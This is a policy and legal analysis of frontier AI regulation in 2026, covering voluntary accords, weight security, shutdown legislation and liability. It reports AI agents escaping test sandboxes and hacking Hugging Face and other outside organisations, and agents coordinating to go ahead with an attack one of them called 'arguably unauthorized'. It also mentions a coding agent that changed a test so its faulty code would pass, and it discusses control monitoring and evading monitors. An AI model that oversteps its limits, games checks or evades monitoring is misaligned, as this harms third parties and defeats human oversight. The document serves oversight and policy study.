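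A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but deciding what the auditor will measure is harder. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose both. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, but until they agree, each of the six audits could use a different definition of adequate control. The auditors will report to the board committee, and the public will see their findings only if the company releases them.

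Breaking the promises could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) warns that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a public company misled investors about its compliance. Buyers may also write the four layers into their contracts, which would extend them to companies that never signed. The Accord suggests that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

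Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as light and reliant on corporate self-policing. The approach's best feature is that it took effect immediately, while the bills in Congress were still drafts. However, no Chinese developer signed the accord, and the ARTEX attackers mostly used Chinese models.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

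Anthropic's safety policy shows how a voluntary promise can change. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause developing stronger models if it could not make them adequately safe. For years this was one of the strictest commitments any frontier developer had made.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe.

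That argument has some merit, because a pause by one company would do little about hacking ability if a competitor released an equally capable model a month later. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the company dropped it as competition made a pause more expensive. Under such pressure, companies may well keep promises that cost them little, but they are much more likely to abandon a promise to stop earning money while others continue. Governments had no say in Anthropic's decision.

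Developers sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standards, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. Anthropic's abandoned pledge doesn't prove that self-regulation always fails, but it supports Amodei's later proposal for independent tests and a government power to block models. A rule that binds every developer would remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

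The laws described above would not have prevented the change. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why. The European Code requires a list of changes and a framework that matches the state of the art, so the Commission would have grounds to object to a weaker one.

### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights bypasses tiered access and can use the model as freely as an open-weight one.

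Large model files take time to steal, which helps defenders somewhat. Copying the 2.8 terabytes of a model as large as Kimi K3 at 100 megabits per second would take about two and a half days. If the developer capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at 10 megabits per second, the copy would take 26 days, giving defenders far more time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. These limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive, so developers also need to encrypt the weights, restrict who can access them and require a second person to approve any copy.

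Under the EU Code, a developer must state which attackers its security should withstand, including outside criminals and its own staff. The security measures do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but each strong open-weight release therefore reduces the number of closed models that developers must guard.

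California requires a large developer to describe how it secures its unreleased weights but doesn't set a security standard. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This provision therefore wouldn't require a developer to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service copied a Critical-level model and used it quietly for a year. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches is much better suited to this danger, because officials could warn likely targets before the thief used the model.

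A developer can hardly be expected to keep out a determined intelligence service alone. Joe O'Brien, Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued in a May 2026 memo that federal agencies should help. They want the agencies to speed up technical standards for high-security data centres, test advanced protections with the industry, and gather more intelligence on how adversaries develop and use frontier AI. They also propose extending security partnerships to the facilities that hold frontier model weights, so that government and companies can detect threats together, according to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*.

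These proposals assign the work to government, and the threat detection would be voluntary. They would still make it easier to write a legal duty for developers. At present, a statute can require only "adequate" protection, a term that a court would struggle to apply. Once a technical standard exists, lawmakers can require developers to meet it for models above a certain capability and let inspectors check compliance.

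### Do these laws govern only paperwork?

The main complaint about these laws is that a developer can comply with most of them by producing documents. Under California's SB 53, a developer can write a modest framework, follow it, and still release a model that writes zero-day exploits. The law doesn't require an official to approve the model or allow the state to order a recall.

The complaint is weaker in Europe, where the Commission can test a model and remove it from the market. Even there, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The organisations, joined by the researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also urge the Commission to use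 all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

Defenders of the laws reply that regulators need information before they can control anything. A government that does not know which models exist, how they perform or how often they cause trouble would have to guess at the threshold for a ban. The European experience supports this to some extent, because the Commission's November questions built on incident reports that the Act had required. Reporting duties also cost developers far less than a licence would, so a mistake in drafting them does less damage.

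That reply depends on somebody reading the documents and testing their claims. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more people. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

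Spot checks would make developers' reports much harder to fake. An official could pick a few results from a report and run the same tests again. Repeating GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy would cost only about $2,000 in computing, at its median cost of $168 a run. Most of the expense would be keeping the cyber ranges up to date and paying people who can tell whether a developer chose an easy test. The Commission already has the legal power to make such checks, while California would have to amend SB 53 or reach an agreement with the developers.

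## Accidents during testing, and powers to shut systems down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into at least four outside organisations during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Neither company meant its agents to leave the test. Most rules for frontier models apply only once a developer releases a model, so they were unlikely to prevent these accidents. Proposed remedies range from voluntary safety practices to giving the US government the power to order a shutdown.

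### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could write exploits, with their safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got past both limits and searched other companies' systems for the test answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main victim was Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

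The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read in a public description of the test that a correct answer alone was not enough. OpenAI's own scoring didn't apply that rule, so the attack could not have improved their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's system, and a third then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

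The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Before that, an agent had broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. According to Dubach, Hugging Face recorded 17,613 separate actions. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

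The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack the next day, told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly but was slow to notice it. Its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alarm. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how serious it was. They repaired the affected server and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

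OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore can't explain why OpenAI missed the warning signs in May and June. To learn that, outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, which is unusually frank about the company's mistakes.

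### Anthropic's cases and others

Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered the working systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given them real internet access, KultureGeek reports. Claude got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services, without needing any newly discovered flaws.

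Anthropic disclosed the three cases on 30 July. The earliest tests were in April, so the longest delay was at least three months. Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately informed the European Commission before they went public, according to the Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

These accidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits of their task, while the Claude models appear to have carried out the kind of attack the testers wanted, but on targets the testers thought were simulated. Training a model to respect its limits might have prevented the first accident but would have done less to prevent the second, where somebody needed to check the network connection. Irregular's mistake means that a law requiring outside testing should also set containment rules for the testers.

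OpenAI's agents have caused trouble beyond the wiki in Graz. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists access to the Australian Medicare portal among the incidents it tracks.

### AISI's simulated test

AISI has measured how often a model attacks something outside its task. On 28 September it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they rely on.

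AISI ran the whole test in simulation, so the attacks reached no real system. It also ran Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, and the public version would probably make such attacks less often. But developers also test models with reduced safeguards, which makes the result relevant to accidents like the one in July.

Even a low rate matters when a developer runs a test many times. If the runs were independent, ten runs of Astra in that setting would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one such attack, and ten runs of Sol about 48%. These figures apply only to a setting that gives the model an opportunity to attack, but they suggest that developers should assume some agents will try to leave a test, and should build test environments that can contain them.

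### Why rules that start at release come too late

OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a law requiring review before release would not have applied to it, however early the review began. A rule on internal use, like the one in the draft SAFE AI Act, could have covered it.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Constantin reports that lawyers have argued this exempts the summer's accidents from the Act. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official disagrees and says the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market.

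The lawyers have a decent argument about the wording. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That would cover a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients, but not agents that escape by accident and attack another company, because nobody planned a trial and the attack was not the system's intended purpose.

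The Commission's best answer is probably Article 55, whose duty to assess and reduce risks covers developing a model as well as selling it. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the developer broke its duty by running a dangerous test without adequate precautions, even though the test was research.

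The outcome may depend on whether the model was for sale. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so a developer could hardly use it for a model already on sale at the time of the test. It would have a much better defence for a model it never intended to sell. This would be odd, since an unreleased model can do just as much damage to a third party.

The Commission has gathered information without waiting for an answer to the legal question. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, it sent its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin reports that in its first requests, the AI Office asked developers whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which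 developers lost control of their models.

If the Commission opens formal proceedings, the companies could challenge its reading of the exemption in court. Legislators could settle the matter sooner by amending the exemption so that it no longer applies once a test affects systems outside the developer's control.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The American government's first detailed response was a list of ten voluntary practices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 16 October for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

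The list defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, as National Law Review explains. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which agents come close to causing a control incident.

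An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The ARTEX intrusions would not normally count either, because people directed them. The Hugging Face attack fits the definition well. Anthropic's cases are less certain, since the testers had set up an attack exercise and a human error exposed real targets. But the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness that human error introduced.

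Unlike California's law, the definition has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, which makes it much better suited to early warnings. OpenAI's agents had hurt nobody outside the company when they first reached the internet in May, but a report then would have been more useful than one in August.

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Before a test, the developer should assume that agents will often find mistakes in its controls. It should give agents only the access they need, assess the risks, and start only when its leaders accept the remaining risk. During the test, it should monitor the agents at several levels and place decoys that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area. It should also protect the monitors, because an agent's output might contain an attack on them.

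If something goes wrong, the developer should automatically stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and save the evidence. Before restarting, it should show that its new controls work, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether they would have caught it. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting this standard in July, when its agents regained internet access as soon as it rebuilt the server.

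The practices also call for developers to notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including organisations whose systems were used only to reach another target. In the July attack, that would include the Modal customer. After making any reports the law requires, developers should voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses.

These practices are voluntary. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits. That would put some pressure on a careless developer, but mostly after an accident. A law could require the most important practices, such as automatic shutdown and proof that new controls work before a restart, without specifying every technical detail.

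### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has proposed that developers should write a safety case before each large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Regulators already use them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer would have to state what could go wrong, explain why its precautions were adequate, and give evidence for each step.

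Suppose OpenAI had prepared one for its research model. A central claim would have been that the agents could not reach the internet. The evidence might have included the network settings and the results of attempts to break out. The unauthorised access in late May would have disproved the claim, so OpenAI would have had to stop until it had repaired its controls.

A safety case works only if somebody updates it when new evidence arrives. Some OpenAI staff already knew about the internet access, but the information did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage. Those leaders could have signed, in good faith, a safety case that was already wrong. An outside reviewer with access to the incident records would have had a better chance of catching the mistake. It would also help to name one person who must stop the run if a central claim fails.

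The ten practices include something similar, a structured risk assessment before each training run, though one assessment can cover several runs. Either approach would apply much earlier than a review before release. Defining a "large" run is the harder problem, because a short period of extra training can make an existing model considerably better at hacking.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack did not inspire the bill, since the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). The sponsors later cited the attack as an example of the danger.

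The bill applies to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year.

Companies that meet these tests would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Under the July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), this means any of the following:

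- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

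If DHS decided, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so each day's maximum penalty for defying an order would equal roughly two weeks of that revenue.

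### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises two doubts about the bill, because the attack began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The table shows how the bill's requirements apply to the research model that caused most of the damage.

| Requirement | The research model in July 2026 | Met? |
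|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million of computing | Comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably |
| Available to third parties | OpenAI used it only internally | No |
| $500 million in revenue the year before | It had earned nothing | No |
| A type of incident the bill covers | The agents broke through OpenAI's restrictions and attacked outsiders | Probably, as a loss of control |
| Outside structured testing | The attack began during an evaluation | Probably not |

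DHS could try to get around the second and third problems by arguing that OpenAI is a covered company because of its other models, and that the bill then applies to everything the company runs. But the text ties both availability and revenue to "such technology", which appears to mean the same system that cost over $100 million to develop. A strict reading would also exclude every new product. A model released in September 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so it could not qualify until 2027 at the earliest, when it might already have a successor. DHS could fix this when it updates the definitions.

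The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. DHS could argue that the environment stopped being "controlled" when the agents reached the internet, so the exercise no longer met the bill's definition of red-teaming. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and doesn't require to be controlled. OpenAI's reading fits the text better, so an evaluation could remain exempt even after its agents had broken into another company.

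The earlier warning signs might be more likely to count as reportable, because they arose during training runs, which are not obviously tests. If the bill had covered the model, and if the internal team's knowledge in late May counted as OpenAI's knowledge, the company would have had to report by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If the deadline instead ran from 20 July, the report would not have been due until 4 August, when the events were already public.

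A simple amendment would help by applying the exclusion only while a test's effects stay inside systems whose owners have agreed to the test. Developers could then keep testing dangerous behaviour without filing a report every time a model misbehaved in simulation, but they would have to report any effects that spread beyond those systems.

### What a shutdown order can stop

A shutdown works best on a closed model. The developer can stop the model for one agent, one customer or the whole service, and every affected agent then stops choosing new commands.

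A shutdown can't undo what the agents have already done. Programs they have installed on other machines may keep running, stolen passwords work until somebody changes them, and data they have published, such as the test data that OpenAI's agents copied from Hugging Face, stays public. A shutdown order also can't stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model. DHS would face the same difficulty if an agent copied its own closed model to an outside machine, so the bill sensibly treats unauthorised access to a model's own weights as a loss of control.

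A shutdown order can also come too late. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and had spread through several groups of servers by the next day. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. DHS could not have sent an order to the right company before 20 July, because OpenAI itself didn't know its agents were responsible, and by then OpenAI was already stopping the test. The duty to have a working off switch would have helped more than the power to order its use, if OpenAI had connected the switch to an automatic alarm. An order would matter more if a developer knew about the danger and refused to act.

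Shutting down a widely used model can also cause harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. A hospital might use the model to schedule operations, and a security team might be using it to fight the attack that prompted the order. The bill would have DHS consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would often be good enough if only the new one was dangerous.

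### How a government could misuse the power

The bill is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack, but it is rather broad for models already in use. It counts a system pursuing an unintended goal as a loss of control, even if no damage results. Ordinary products do this fairly often in small ways, for example when a coding agent changes a test so that its faulty program passes. A hostile administration could probably find a covered incident at almost any large developer if it looked hard enough.

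The order would also take effect before anyone outside the government had reviewed it. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court in Washington. An administration could therefore disrupt a critic's business for several days even if the company eventually won. It might also use the threat of an order to get concessions.

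The bill could also harm users. After an incident, DHS could order a company to suspend accounts that it considered at risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service. Terms of service prohibit a lot of harmless behaviour, and the bill gives suspended users no appeal of their own.

The bill does require DHS to act in proportion to the incident and to explain each order to Congress. However, companies' nonpublic reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders would have little evidence to judge whether an order was justified. Congress could require written reasons, as with a power to block releases. It could also require DHS to get a court's approval to keep an order in force beyond a few days, and reserve full shutdown for serious and immediate danger, with slower or narrower measures for lesser incidents.

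Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass in time, he could try again with a revised text after he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

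## Who is liable when an AI system breaks into a computer

A shutdown order can stop an attack, but it doesn't punish anyone or compensate the victim. Computer-crime law can punish a person who directs an AI model to break into a computer. It doesn't apply well when an agent breaks in without any human intending it, as happened at Hugging Face. The victim of such a break-in can still sue the developer, most likely for negligence.

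### What computer-crime law forbids

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. As Lawfare explains, the ruling means that using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not by itself a crime under the Act.

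Courts have not settled whose permission an AI agent needs. In March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help Amazon's customers shop, according to Wu. The customers had let the agent use their accounts, but Amazon objected. Kerr (2026) reports in *AI Agents and the CFAA* that an appeals court heard the case in June. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are simpler in this respect, because nobody with any right to the system gave permission.

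The Act also requires prosecutors to show that the defendant meant to access the computer and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A first offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the motive was financial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. Intentionally causing serious damage can bring ten years. A victim who has lost at least $5,000 within a year can generally sue under the Act, but not over negligent software design.

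Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly makes unauthorised access a crime only if the intruder knows it is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years for simple access and life for attacks that seriously damage human welfare or national security. The Act also makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for an offence. A prosecutor could bring that charge against the developer of a tool like ARTEX, but would have to prove that the developer held that belief.

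### Two attacks compared

Suppose an operator tells ARTEX to break into a hospital and copy its patient records. The table compares how the CFAA's main offence applies to this case and to the attack on Hugging Face.

| What prosecutors must prove | ARTEX operator and the hospital | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant accessed a computer | Yes, through the agents | Disputed; OpenAI's agents did, but no employee told them to |
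| The access was unauthorised | Yes | Yes |
| The access obtained information | Yes | Yes, including login details and some private data |
| A person intended the access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised | Yes; the operator chose the target | Nobody has shown this |

The law fits the hospital attack well. The operator can be liable without knowing which vulnerability the agents used, just as someone who hires a burglar doesn't need to know which window the burglar opened. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), President Trump ordered the Attorney General in June to prioritise such cases, and the order mentions people who use AI agents to gain unlawful access. The model's developer would normally be safe from prosecution, because helping with a crime is an offence only if the helper means to help.

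A vaguer instruction would be harder to judge. If a manager tells an agent to get a competitor's customer list and doesn't ask how, the manager may claim to have expected a web search. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the manager thought a break-in was highly likely and took steps to avoid finding out.

The agents' conduct at Hugging Face would probably have been a crime if a human had done the same, according to the law firms Alston & Bird (2026) and Mishcon de Reya (*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*). But an agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be guilty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls this a responsibility gap, because the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, but its guilt depends on what specific employees intended,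 according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*.

### Could prosecutors charge OpenAI anyway?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports of the attack would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him alongside lawyers who disagree about whether the CFAA applies. Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds the missing element of criminal intent, which the law doesn't recognize in a model.

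In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. He said he meant no damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he intended the program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the test, so the Morris case doesn't help a prosecutor much.

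Three lawyers, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that another CFAA offence, recklessly causing damage, could apply to a company that turned off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But although the damage need only be reckless, this offence also requires the unauthorised access to be intentional.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first developer to suffer such an accident can claim ignorance, because every later one knows what its agents can do. That would make a later accident much harder to excuse, but it would not prove that somebody knew about the particular break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law.

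The strongest evidence against OpenAI is that some of its staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, and others restarted the tests in July. Some American courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, but they are much less willing to use that combined knowledge to infer an intention that no employee had. Anthropic's testers thought their targets were simulated, so they didn't know that the access was unauthorised.

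Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the attack, according to Above the Law. By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

Congress could create a new offence for accidental break-ins by AI agents, but Bailey doubts that this would help, since computer-crime laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. A crime of carelessly losing control of an agent could send an engineer to prison for a wrong network setting, and it would discourage staff from reporting mistakes. A narrower offence, such as one for managers who knowingly let their agents keep attacking outsiders, would be easier to defend.

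### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. LASST says OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It wants the court to bar the agents from accessing other people's systems without permission and to make OpenAI change its development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

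Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer-crime law and on a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer-crime law requires. It therefore alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Atkins's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026).

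LASST also has to show that the attack harmed LASST itself. It says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. In 2023, California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association under the state's unfair competition law, so the claim has some chance. Hugging Face would have a much more direct claim.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. He says in his filing that several dozen hacks took place without OpenAI's knowledge. That allegation supports a claim of poor supervision, but it would undermine a criminal charge. Alabama has opened an investigation, after its attorney general joined 14 other Republican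 attorneys general in asking OpenAI to preserve documents, according to MLex (2026).

### Negligence

Lawyers told Minnesota Lawyer that negligence is the most likely basis for a civil claim (*Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, 2026). The victim must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. The victim does not have to prove that anyone intended the attack.

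Hugging Face could make a good case that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. In May, researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI, published the test that the agents were later taking. According to seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, GPT-5.5 had retrieved 210 of the hidden pieces of text that prove a successful attack, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different vulnerability from the one assigned. OpenAI should have taken this as a warning that its models would look for other ways to get a result, although using the wrong vulnerability inside a test is very different from attacking another company. The unauthorised internet access in May was a much more specific warning.

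Since July, Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed accidents of their own. The next developer will find it even harder to call one unforeseeable.

Victims may not recover money even if they prove that a developer was careless. Many American states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which might include the cost of investigating an intrusion. Developers could also argue that a victim with weak passwords was partly to blame, and courts may then reduce the payment.

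In September, senators discussed a statutory duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Congress could refer to the ten testing practices that federal agencies published in October, which would give courts something more specific to apply than a general idea of caution.

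### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. American courts developed it for physical goods, and it is hard to apply to software agents, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out. It also normally covers only products that a company has supplied to others, so it may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which was never for sale.

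Several proposals would treat AI systems as products. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. The company using a system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and able to pay, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would cover financial harm as well as injury and property damage, and would treat anyone who substantially modifies a system as its developer.

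The EU has already passed such a law. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. The court can also order the developer to disclose evidence, which would help a victim who has no access to the model's records.

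The directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face would have recovered nothing under it. A patient injured because an AI agent disabled hospital equipment could bring a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, and it covers the destruction or corruption of personal files but not a leak of them.

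The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model would probably be exempt, but a company that gives away a model's weights to attract paying customers might not be.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving criminal intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

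Two years ago Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman and then a commissioner, opposed penalising Rytr for making a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson warned this would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation. His objection would apply to an ARTEX attack, where a customer misuses someone else's model, but much less to a case where a company's own agents attack an outsider during its own test.

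The FTC might struggle to show that an attack on one business injured consumers. A deception case could be easier if a developer had advertised safeguards that it didn't use. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first breach of its basic ban on unfair practices. It usually obtains an order first, then seeks fines if the company violates that order. Years of outside audits under such an order could burden a developer more than a modest fine.

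### Liability under the SAFE AI Act draft

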